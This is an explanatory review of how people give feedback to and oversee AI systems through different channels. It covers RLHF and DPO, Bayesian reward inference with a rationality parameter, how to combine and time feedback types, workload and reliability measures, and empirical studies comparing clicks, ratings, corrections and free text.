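# Human Feedback and Oversight of AI Across Senses and Input Channels

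## What is a human in the loop, and what is a feedback channel?

A human in the loop is a person whose input affects how an AI system learns or what it does while it runs. The input may be a label on a photograph, a click on the better of two chatbot answers, a hand on a robot's arm or a press on an emergency stop. A channel is the sense or device that carries a signal between the person and the system. Keyboards, microphones, cameras, joysticks and electrodes on the scalp carry signals to the system, while screens, loudspeakers and vibrating seats carry signals to the person. Chatbot training usually relies on one narrow combination of channels, in which a person reads two written answers and clicks on one. Other channels can change how long a judgment takes, how much detail it contains and how often two people agree.

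### Where people enter

Before and during training, people supply data and judgments by labelling images, writing sample answers or choosing between outputs. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in which data scientists spent about 80% of their time on data processing. One way to reduce this work is to find the few examples that the current model fails to recognise, ask a person to label those, train on the new labels and repeat. Researchers call this active learning, and the person who supplies the labels an oracle. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) points out that in practice the oracle is a human who makes mistakes, although theoretical work treats the oracle as a source of true labels.

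People also steer systems already in use. A user rephrases a request, tells a household robot to stop mopping and vacuum first, or pushes its arm away from a vase. The effect is immediate and may end with the task, but it can also last if developers record the moment when a person took over and train on it later. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) lists learning from such interventions as an existing technique, alongside learning from demonstrations and preferences.

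The third role is to watch a running system and stop it when it goes wrong. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the EU AI Act's human-oversight rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The rule requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools" but does not specify a channel. It is not yet in force for most of the systems it targets. The law firm Orrick reports in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that an amendment moved the start date for the high-risk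 uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Channel and feedback type

Suppose a chatbot offers two answers and the user finds the second one worse. The user can click on the first, say "this answer is worse" aloud, or frown while reading the second. The channel differs each time, but the feedback type, meaning what the signal conveys, is always a comparison that favors the first answer. Other feedback types are ratings, corrections, demonstrations and explanations. One channel can carry several types, since a person can rate, correct and explain in one spoken sentence.

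The distinction matters because signals need different amounts of processing before they become training data. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats every piece of feedback as a raw measurement that software must translate into a target and a value. The target is the behaviour the feedback concerns, and the value is how good or bad the person found it. A click needs almost no translation, because the button already fixes both. The spoken sentence needs speech recognition and then a program that turns the wording into a number, such as −1, 0 or +1. The frown needs a camera and a classifier for facial expressions. Even a perfect classifier would not identify the target, because the user may be frowning at the answer, at one word in it or at a noise outside.

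The click and the spoken verdict are explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose to instruct the system. The frown is implicit feedback, which software detects from a person's behaviour or body although the person did not mean it as instruction. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) lists gaze tracking, expression recognition and gesture classification as common ways to collect implicit feedback.

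Papers define explicit and implicit feedback differently. Metz and colleagues count speech and gestures as implicit even when they are deliberate, because software has to interpret them, and they treat the person's intention separately. Li's *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) adds a multi-modal class for methods that combine signals. Classifying feedback by intention makes channels easier to compare. Clicked and spoken verdicts fall in the same class, so an experimenter can change the channel while keeping the person's intention fixed. Gestures can then be explicit, like a wave telling a robot to back off, or implicit, like a flinch.

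### How models learn from people

The simplest method is imitation learning. A person performs the task, such as writing a good answer or guiding a robot's arm to a cup, and training makes the model more likely to do the same in similar situations. This requires someone who can do the task and a channel through which they can do it well. If a joystick makes the operator's movements jerky, the jerks go into the training data. A demonstration also shows one good way to act but usually not how bad the alternatives are.

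Judging is often easier than doing, and reinforcement learning can make use of judgments. In reinforcement learning a system tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for how well they went, and shifts towards actions that earn more. A game can supply the number through its score. Nothing comparable exists for a tactful answer or a neatly folded shirt, and no person could score every attempt that training requires. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores that people's judgments imply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the pieces together. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard loop, which for a chatbot runs as follows:

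1. A model that can already produce passable answers writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
3. The reward model trains on these choices until it tends to give the chosen answer the higher score.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers.

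In the last step, developers usually keep the chatbot close to its starting point, because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer that people judged and its scores can be wrong for answers far from those. Developers can also repeat the process. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes refining the reward model with new human judgments of the updated chatbot's answers. Human labour remains a large part of the cost. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls large, high-quality sets of preferences expensive and slow to collect.

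Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train the chatbot directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference to limit how far the chatbot drifts.

For both methods, the basic record of a human judgment shows only which of two answers the person preferred for a given prompt. It does not show whether the person read or heard the answers, or how long they took to choose. Unless developers store these facts separately and use them in training, the algorithm treats a confident choice the same as a near guess.

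### Which properties of feedback depend on the channel

Metz and colleagues produced the most detailed classification of these options. They surveyed 141 papers from 2008 to 2024, sorted human feedback along nine dimensions, and condensed the many quality measures in the literature into seven criteria. Four of the dimensions and three of the criteria directly concern channels.

| Dimension or criterion | Meaning | Where the channel comes in |
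|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the person evaluates, instructs, describes or intends nothing | Buttons suit evaluation; moving a robot's arm suits instruction; brain responses need no intention |
| Expression form | Whether software can use the signal directly or must interpret it | A slider gives a number; a gesture needs a model to read it |
| Choice set size | How many different signals the person can give | Two for a thumb up or down, a handful for a rating scale, a continuum for force or gaze |
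| Exclusivity | Whether the signal stands alone or accompanies others | A click can be the only source, or one beside voice and face |
| Ease | The mental effort and time that feedback costs | Reactions cost almost nothing; demonstrations can demand concentration |
| Definiteness | How well the system can pin down the signal and its uncertainty | Cameras and body sensors add errors of their own |
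| Precision | How stable the feedback is when the same case comes up again | Interpreting speech, faces or gestures adds variation |

Feedback that is easier to give tends to be less precise. Implicit signals take the person little effort, so a system can gather them for hours, but the sensor that records them and the model that interprets them may both be wrong. Adding a second channel can correct the bias of the first, but it can also add variation when the two disagree. The framework does not settle these trade-offs, which have to be tested empirically. Its statements about quality are often expectations drawn from earlier work and from reasoning about the categories. For example, Metz and colleagues expect comparisons of observed behaviour to be the most consistent type of feedback, and demonstrations to vary more because the person chooses from a vast range of possible actions. The framework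 is most useful as a list of things that an experiment on channels should control.

### Measuring the human contribution

Comparing feedback channels requires measuring both the quality of what people contribute and the change in the model that learns from it. Quality includes accuracy, agreement between people, level of detail, time taken and workload. Time is easy to record, but accuracy requires a known right answer. Questions of taste or tone have none, so researchers often measure agreement instead.

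Percentage agreement is easy to read but can mislead, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Many studies therefore report inter-rater reliability, often as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Reliability is the share of the variance (a measure of spread) in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate this with six invented measurements of spinal movement. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. They suggest reading values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent, but stress that no standard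 threshold exists.

An ICC can measure the reliability of a single rater or of the average of several, and the two values can differ widely. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts, some by reading the answers and others by listening to them. For a single rater, the ICC was 0.31 in audio and 0.24 in text, both poor. For the average of about nine raters, it rose to 0.81 and 0.74, because individual errors partly cancel out. Neither gap between audio and text was statistically significant. Koo and Li advise judging an ICC by its 95% confidence interval instead of the single figure. By that rule, the averaged ratings have "moderate to good" reliability in both formats, with intervals of 0.73 to 0.85 for audio and 0.65 to 0.79 for text.

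The ICC can be low even when raters largely agree, because if all the answers are about equally good, small rating errors account for most of the variation in ratings. It can also be high when the ratings are inaccurate, since raters can share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s, originally for aviation. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, each person also compares these six in all 15 pairs and picks the one in each pair that matters more to workload, and these picks determine the weights for the overall score. Many researchers now skip this step and take the plain average, known as Raw TLX. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task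 Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and just as sensitive in the rest.

The total score can hide important differences between channels. Suppose someone corrects a robot by typing and rates the six items 70, 10, 40, 30, 60 and 30, in the order above. With hand gestures, the same person gives 30, 70, 40, 30, 50 and 20. Both sets average 40, which hides the fact that typing was more tiring mentally and gesturing more tiring physically. The standard items can also miss the strain that a particular device causes. *Just Like This* (2026), a study of graphics interfaces with sustained hand use, added a separate question on arm and hand tiredness because the TLX item on physical demand is meant for whole-body effort. The performance item is also easy to misread. It commonly runs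 from good to poor, so a high number means that people thought they did badly.

Performance also does not always reflect workload. Hart notes that people may do a hard task well while under unacceptable strain, and that watching for rare events, which looks undemanding, can produce very high workload through boredom. Much AI oversight consists of watching for rare events. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high, so TLX results are most useful for comparing conditions within one study.

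### Measuring the change in the model

Researchers also compare channels by how the feedback affects the model. They train on the feedback from each channel and then run the same test, such as how often the robot completes the task, how well a reward model predicts human choices it has not seen, or how often new judges prefer the retrained chatbot's answers. Better human input need not produce a better model, because the learning algorithm may discard the extra detail, or a large amount of rough feedback may improve the model more than a small amount of careful feedback.

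Which of two channels performs better can also depend on whether an experiment gives them the same number of judgments or the same number of hours. If a judgment takes 30 seconds through one channel and 10 through the other, an hour of work yields 120 judgments through the first and 360 through the second. Giving both channels the same number of judgments favours the more accurate one, while giving them the same number of hours may favour the faster one.

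## How does a learning algorithm use signals from different channels?

A click on the better answer, a shove against a robot's arm and a press on a stop button reach a computer as very different data. To learn one preference from all of them, an algorithm needs a rule that turns each into evidence about the same quantity, the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed such a rule. They treat every signal as a choice from a set of options and assume that people pick better options more often, though not always. The probability that a person picks option c is

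P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) / (the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options)

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably choices follow rewards. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. A value of β means little without a scale for the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities.

The algorithm uses the formula to infer the reward from the person's choice. It starts with many candidate rewards, calculates how probable the choice would be under each, and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the candidates that make the choice likely. The same method works for any signal that fits the formula.

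### What the person chose from

To fit a signal into the formula, a designer has to specify which options the person had and what each option means for the system's behaviour.

| Signal | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | Itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
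| Stop button | Press it or leave it alone | Pressing: the path so far, then standing still. Leaving it: the rest of the planned path |

Comparisons are the simplest case, and developers usually train a chatbot's reward model using this formula with two options. Demonstrations are harder because nobody can list every answer a person might have written or every path a robot arm might have taken. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) lists the usual workarounds, such as sampling some of the alternatives or restricting the method to small worlds and simple rewards.

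The option set also affects how a system should interpret speech. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could literally obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this by weighing the instruction against others the person could have given.

When nobody has recorded which options a person had, the algorithm may assume the wrong ones, and a stop button shows how much this matters. Suppose a robot vacuum is heading for a vase. Carrying on is worth −5 if the owner cares about the vase and +1 if not, while stopping is worth 0 either way. The algorithm starts out considering both possibilities equally likely, and β is 1. If the owner presses stop, the algorithm's probability that the owner cares about the vase rises from 50% to 78.7%. If the owner does nothing, it falls to 0.9%. The algorithm therefore treats doing nothing as the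 stronger evidence, which is reasonable if the owner was watching but badly wrong if the owner was in another room and couldn't press stop.

Researchers also disagree about which options a person is choosing among when they press stop. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the person sees the whole planned route and picks the best point to end it. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a stop becomes more likely as mistakes accumulate, so a press is evidence against the earlier moves as well as the last one.

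### What one choice is worth

Suppose a chatbot offers a brief answer A and a detailed answer B. Under one hypothesis, the person likes brevity and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. Under the other, the person likes detail and A's reward is 1 lower. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the person then picks A.

With β = 1, a person who likes brevity picks A 73.1% of the time and a person who likes detail picks it 26.9% of the time. Seeing the person pick A therefore raises belief in the brevity hypothesis from 50% to 73.1%. With β = 3, it raises that belief to 95.3%. If one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, the choice removes 0.16 bits at β = 1 and 0.72 bits at β = 3, so one pick through the more reliable channel carries about four and a half times as much information.

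Combining channels is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Even odds have log-odds of 0. In this example each choice adds or subtracts its β. If a spoken verdict has β = 1, a click has β = 3 and their errors are independent, then:

- when both favour A, the log-odds are 3 + 1 = 4, and belief in brevity is 98.2%;
- when the click favours A and the spoken verdict favours B, the log-odds are 3 − 1 = 2, and belief in brevity is 88.1%.

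Although the log-odds from the two channels add up, the bits of uncertainty they remove do not. Together the channels remove 0.75 bits on average, only 0.03 more than the click alone. The weak channel can make the result more or less certain but cannot reverse it, so a second channel of this kind may not be worth much effort.

The calculation goes wrong if the algorithm assumes the wrong β. With an assumed β of 3 and a true β of 1, the algorithm is 95.3% sure after a choice that points the right way only 73.1% of the time. The error does more harm when channels conflict, because the algorithm may follow the less reliable one. Suppose a click with a true β of 2 favours B, and a spoken verdict with a true β of 1 favours A. Belief in brevity should fall to 26.9%, but if the designer has assumed a β of 3 for speech, it rises to 73.1%.

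### Fitting β to each feedback type

Ghosal and colleagues point out that earlier work usually set β to 1, or to some other fixed value, for every feedback type. To test whether measuring β helps, they had simulated people give demonstrations, comparisons or stops in small grid worlds where the colour of a square determined its reward. They first gave these people four known rewards, collected five pieces of feedback on each and found the β that best explained the feedback. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1 and about the same results as the true value.

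Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person makes the best choice, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the algorithm assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β rises. In the chatbot example, someone who likes brevity mistakenly picks B 26.9% of the time at β = 1 but only 4.7% of the time at β = 3. An algorithm that assumes the higher value therefore comes close to ruling out the true reward after one mistake. Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing a low β when no good estimate is available.

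They also ran a study in which seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately slippery, while the comparisons were easy. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm could choose which type to request. Seven people are too few to supply β values for other tasks, but the study shows that the interface can make one feedback type much noisier than another.

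The practical obstacle is calibration, which requires people to act as if they wanted something the experimenter chose. This is easy with coloured squares but much harder with tact or humour.

### When demonstrations tell more than comparisons

A demonstration seems bound to carry more information than a comparison, because it is a choice from a vast set rather than between two options. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards fastest at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The simulations used 25 × 25 grid worlds, ten rounds of questions and simulated people who never made mistakes.

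Ghosal and colleagues found that when demonstrations and comparisons had the same β, demonstrations carried more information at high values and comparisons carried more at low ones. At low β, a demonstrator is unreliable and may choose any of a huge number of options, many of which reveal nothing about the reward. A comparison can leave those out and offer two options that differ in the one respect still in doubt. The common approach of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons therefore suits people who can demonstrate well through the device they have, but an awkward joystick could make comparisons more informative.

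Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, describe a reward as a set of weights on known features, such as distance to the goal or contact with lava. Each piece of feedback rules out some combinations of weights. They prove in three propositions that the complete set of comparisons leaves fewer possible rewards than the complete set of demonstrations, corrections or stops. At first, this seems to favour comparisons outright.

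The proof rests on what each type can express. A demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point. Comparisons can convey all of that, and they can also rank two mediocre routes or two routes with different starting points. The result needs strong assumptions:

- people give unlimited feedback and never make mistakes (β is infinite);
- the reward is a weighted sum of features that the algorithm already knows;
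- the person can compare any two routes;
- at least one of the possible rankings does not already follow from the other feedback type.

The order reverses when the number of queries is realistic. In one grid world, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random queries of each type and repeated this 100 times. Demonstrations ruled out the most possible rewards at every number of queries. Comparisons ruled out far fewer at first and came close only at 15 to 20 queries, while corrections and stops levelled off well short of both. These simulated teachers still made no errors, so the experiment does not cover the low-β case in which Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons did better.

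The task can also change the ranking of feedback types. In a grid world with lava, stops did better than comparisons of randomly chosen routes, because the stops came just before the lava, which dominated the reward, while two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched it. Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward undetermined for another. For example, no amount of feedback on a robot in a home without stairs would show how much its owner minds it falling down them.

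### What happened when researchers combined types

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar moments) and comparisons between two such descriptions. They used ten simulated environments, of which six had walking, running or swimming bodies, one had a robot arm and three had highway driving. For each type, they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback, trained a reward model on them and then trained an agent on that model's scores. They repeated the process with five datasets.

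The two descriptive types of feedback generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in Swimmer, one of the walking-and-swimming tasks. In three environments, agents trained on some types of feedback matched the expert agents that had served as simulated teachers. In Swimmer and another task, Ant, agents did much worse than with the true reward. As noise increased, reward models trained on descriptions stayed close to the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons drifted further from it. Comparisons still worked relatively well with less feedback.

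A reward model's closeness to the true reward was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. In the Humanoid environment, agents performed near expert level with reward models that matched the true reward poorly. A study that evaluates only the reward model could therefore rank feedback types differently from one that also trains an agent.

To combine the feedback types, Metz and colleagues put the six reward models on a common scale and averaged their scores, either equally or with more weight on the more certain models. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single type. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In earlier HalfCheetah trials, every pair that left out corrections, the weakest type there, scored higher than either type alone, which suggests that a smaller mix can work better.

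These comparisons are a poor guide to human effort. Ten thousand demonstrations would take people far longer than ten thousand clicks, and it is unclear how anyone would score thousands of groups of similar moments. The simulation was also uneven, because ratings and comparisons came straight from the true reward while demonstrations and corrections came from trained agents of varying skill. In Walker2d, the four agents used as experts scored between 3,717 and 5,860.

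Averaging finished reward models also differs from the log-odds calculation above, because each model has already reduced its feedback to a single score, and the average cannot recover how strongly each piece of feedback supported that score. Baur and colleagues avoid this by learning one reward from all the feedback types at once. They use a separate formula for how a person would respond in each type (comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops), and train to find the reward that best explains all the responses together. They report that this worked better than learning from any single type and produced agents that coped better with changes to the environment. Their feedback was simulated as well, and the method assumes that, for a given reward, errors in one type are unrelated to errors in another.

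### Biased people and shared errors

The formula treats human error as random. Random errors cancel out over many choices, but biases do not. Suppose someone who values brevity clicks on the longer answer every time because it looks more thorough. With β = 1, after ten such clicks the algorithm assigns a 99.995% probability to the wrong conclusion, that the person likes detail, and more clicks raise that probability further.

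In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several biases and compared an algorithm that knew the bias with one that assumed ordinary random error. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the biases did. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a nearby reward because a better one was too far ahead to notice. The algorithm that assumed random error treated this choice as evidence that the nearby reward was almost as good.

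Fitting β repairs some of this damage. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it helped when the person was short-sighted or tended to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not when they were over-optimistic about what would happen next. It also often performed much worse than an algorithm given the true bias. A lower β makes the algorithm give less weight to the person's choices, but it doesn't indicate the direction of their errors.

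However, a model of the person does not have to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model led to only small errors in the inferred reward, both with simulated biases and with real demonstrations. The two results are compatible, since mistaking short-sightedness for random error is not a small error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers a richer model that allows for consistent mistakes and adapts to a particular person over a short episode. It predicted human behaviour better than the standard formula, but the paper left using it to learn rewards for future work.

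Combining channels is also difficult because their errors may be related. Suppose a person misreads a question, clicks on the wrong answer and then praises it aloud. If both channels have β = 1 and the algorithm treats them as independent, its belief in that answer rises to 88.1%. It should have stayed at 73.1%, because the praise only repeated the click's mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect, in which a decision-maker treats agreement between two sources as independent confirmation. Adding more people does not fully solve the problem. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) notes that experts who have similar backgrounds or have already discussed a question may share a bias.

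Results from AI judges suggest how large the effect could be. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten language models judged the same answers, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.2, which made their ten votes worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for this is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation. For two channels with a correlation of 0.5, it gives 1.3 independent signals instead of 2. One person's voice and hand signals come from the same judgment, so their errors could be more closely correlated than those of ten different models. Developers can check this by collecting both signals on questions with known answers and counting how often both are wrong.

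### Choosing what to ask for

The algorithm can use the same mathematics to choose which question to ask. For each question, it works out how much each possible answer would reduce its uncertainty, then averages these reductions, weighted by how likely each answer is. This average is called the expected information gain. In the chatbot example, it is 0.16 bits for a channel with β = 1 and 0.72 bits for one with β = 3. Dividing by the time the person takes to answer can reverse the order. If the weaker channel takes 2 seconds and the stronger one takes 20, the weaker one yields 0.08 bits per second and the stronger one 0.036.

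In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to sorting words into positive and negative. They timed crowd workers on three kinds of question, then used simulated workers, based on real word ratings, to find how many questions the algorithm needed to reach 75% accuracy. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Question | Possible answers | Seconds per answer | Questions needed | Total time |
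|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive (or most negative) of four words and label it | 8 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 120 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest questions, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. When the algorithm chose whichever question offered the most bits of information per second, learning time fell by more than 57% compared with labels alone. Time is only part of the burden on people, since a minute of ranking may be more tiring than a minute of labelling.

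Expected information gain also depends on β, so a wrong β can lead the algorithm to ask the wrong questions. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). Using the correct values to choose questions mattered a great deal here, because the default of 1 made comparisons look less useful than they were. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives a more cautious rule, which is to choose the feedback request whose least helpful answer would reduce error the most.

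A system can also help the person answer its questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot aimed its comparison questions at the features it was still unsure about and explained to the person which features to look at. In simulation, the targeted questions beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

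## Which kind of written feedback repays the effort it takes?

Someone who spots a mistake in an AI-written sentence can click "no", mark the wrong words, replace them or type an explanation. All four use the same screen and keyboard, so comparing them shows how much extra detail helps when the input channel stays the same. A detailed response can carry more information than a click, but this helps only if people keep responding carefully and the model can use what they write.

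### Four ways to check a sentence

The most direct comparison comes from Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*. They recruited 149 people, with a median age of 20, to check descriptions of short video clips online. Half of the descriptions were right, a quarter contained one error, 15% contained two and 10% were wrong throughout. Each person used one method for the whole session:

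- **Yes/no:** say whether the description is accurate.
- **Marking:** select the wrong words.
- **Correcting:** select the wrong words and type replacements.
- **Free text:** write anything, including a new description or extra details.

A session covered up to 100 descriptions and lasted at most 30 minutes. The researchers kept the 136 people whose quality scores averaged at least 60%, and analysed only the descriptions that contained errors.

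Yes/no feedback was fastest, followed by marking. Correcting and free text took longest, with no significant overall difference between them. Marking was slower than yes/no by 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and free text was slower than yes/no by 4.8. The researchers adjusted the times for the length of the clip and of the description, so the results can be used to rank the methods but not to tell how many judgments each would yield in an hour.

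Free text also had the highest average quality, by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, while the other three methods did not differ significantly from one another. Part of this lead comes from the scoring. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four components (subject, action, object and place). If the object is wrong, someone who overlooks the error when marking still earns 3/4 for leaving the other three alone, but someone who overlooks it and clicks "yes" earns 0. A free-text writer who fixes the error and adds a correct fifth detail can earn 5/4. Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on how the scores changed over time.

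Free text scored highest for the first 75 descriptions. In the last 25, it scored below marking and correcting, and people writing free text became faster than those making corrections. Its score fell by 2.0 standard deviations from the first quarter to the last. Scores for marking and correcting fell less, perhaps because both direct attention to individual words.

Shahriari and colleagues suggest fatigue and loss of focus as the cause, but they recorded only time and quality, not how tired people felt. The time limit may also have contributed, since finishing 100 descriptions in 30 minutes leaves 18 seconds for each, including watching the clip. People using a slow method may have been rushing by the end.

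### What the models gained

In a second experiment, the same team fine-tuned two models that process video and text, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA, on each kind of feedback. The task was to determine whether a description matched its clip. The team also had a language model, Llama 3, rewrite the three simpler kinds of feedback as full sentences, to test whether feedback that takes less effort to give could replace free text.

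| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, original | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten | Video-LLaVA, original | Video-LLaVA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Marking | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Correcting | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Before any rewriting, free text gave the highest accuracy in both models. Yes/no feedback took people less time than marking, yet it did as well in one model and better in the other. Rewriting the feedback with Llama 3 helped only the corrections, which already contained the right words. In Video-LLaVA, rewritten corrections beat free text. A bare "no" didn't show what was wrong, so Llama 3 often invented an error.

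This ranking is based on only 100 video clips, with 80 used for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. If each test clip counted once, a single clip would change the accuracy by 10 percentage points, which equals the gap between free text and yes/no in both models. An accuracy such as 83.6% implies more than ten test items, presumably because several people commented on each clip, but their comments are still about the same ten videos.

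The test also gave the models the human feedback. In the yes/no condition, the prompt stated that the user had answered "no" and then asked whether the description was accurate, so a model could score well by repeating the user's answer without using the video. The results therefore show how well a model uses a person's comment on the clip it is judging, which matters for systems where someone checks every output. Only a test without the comments could show which feedback best teaches a model to judge new clips on its own.

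### When detail feels like work

Feedback with more possible responses does not always take more effort to give. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, analysed data from 144 online workers. Each worker tried four types of feedback. Half gave feedback on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning photographs.

| Type | Spacecraft | Photographs |
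|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | Land the craft with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Labelling | Give a landing a thumbs up or down | Give a caption a thumbs up or down |
| Comparing | Pick the better of two landings | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Select the best part of a landing | Select the part of the photograph that best justifies a caption |

In both tasks, marking took the longest, and people found it the most demanding and frustrating. Demonstrating was among the easiest, although it allows by far the most possible responses. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts and do not consider every word they know before typing a caption. In the spacecraft task, comparing took longer and felt harder than labelling, perhaps partly because people had two videos to watch.

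The people checking video descriptions in the study by Shahriari and colleagues had much less trouble with marking. This may be because a wrong word is easier to identify than the exact start and end of the "best part" of a landing.

Koppol and colleagues also measured workload by asking people to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the assumption that a busier mind reacts more slowly. In the photograph task, people reacted fastest while marking, the type of feedback they had rated hardest. The researchers suggest that the longer task may have given people more chances to respond to the circle. The ratings and reaction times clearly do not capture the same thing, and neither measures whether the feedback was accurate. The study measured people's confidence in their answers but did not train a model on those answers.

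A survey by Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, describes how the type of feedback affects training data by determining the form of each label and by changing the person's workload, and therefore how many mistakes they make. The survey found no study that had measured how differences in workload or ease of use affected the trained model. The video experiments come closer, but they did not compare models trained on feedback from early and late in the session, so they don't show whether the fall in free-text quality affected the models.

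### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Developers who train reward models on choices instead of ratings assume that people compare more reliably than they rate. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 pairs of chatbot answers. Thirty-three people in a graduate computer science course rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer in each pair. Two people judged each pair. The researchers converted the ratings into implied choices, so that a 4 and a 2 counted as a preference for the first answer. They found no quality advantage for the direct choices.

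Two other studies found higher agreement when people compared pairs. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) had professional translators either mark errors in one translation at a time or pick the better of two. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings, first with ratings from 1 to 5 and then in pairs. In the table, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The studies used different formulas, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

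| Material | Judged one at a time | Chosen in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Translations, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.24 |
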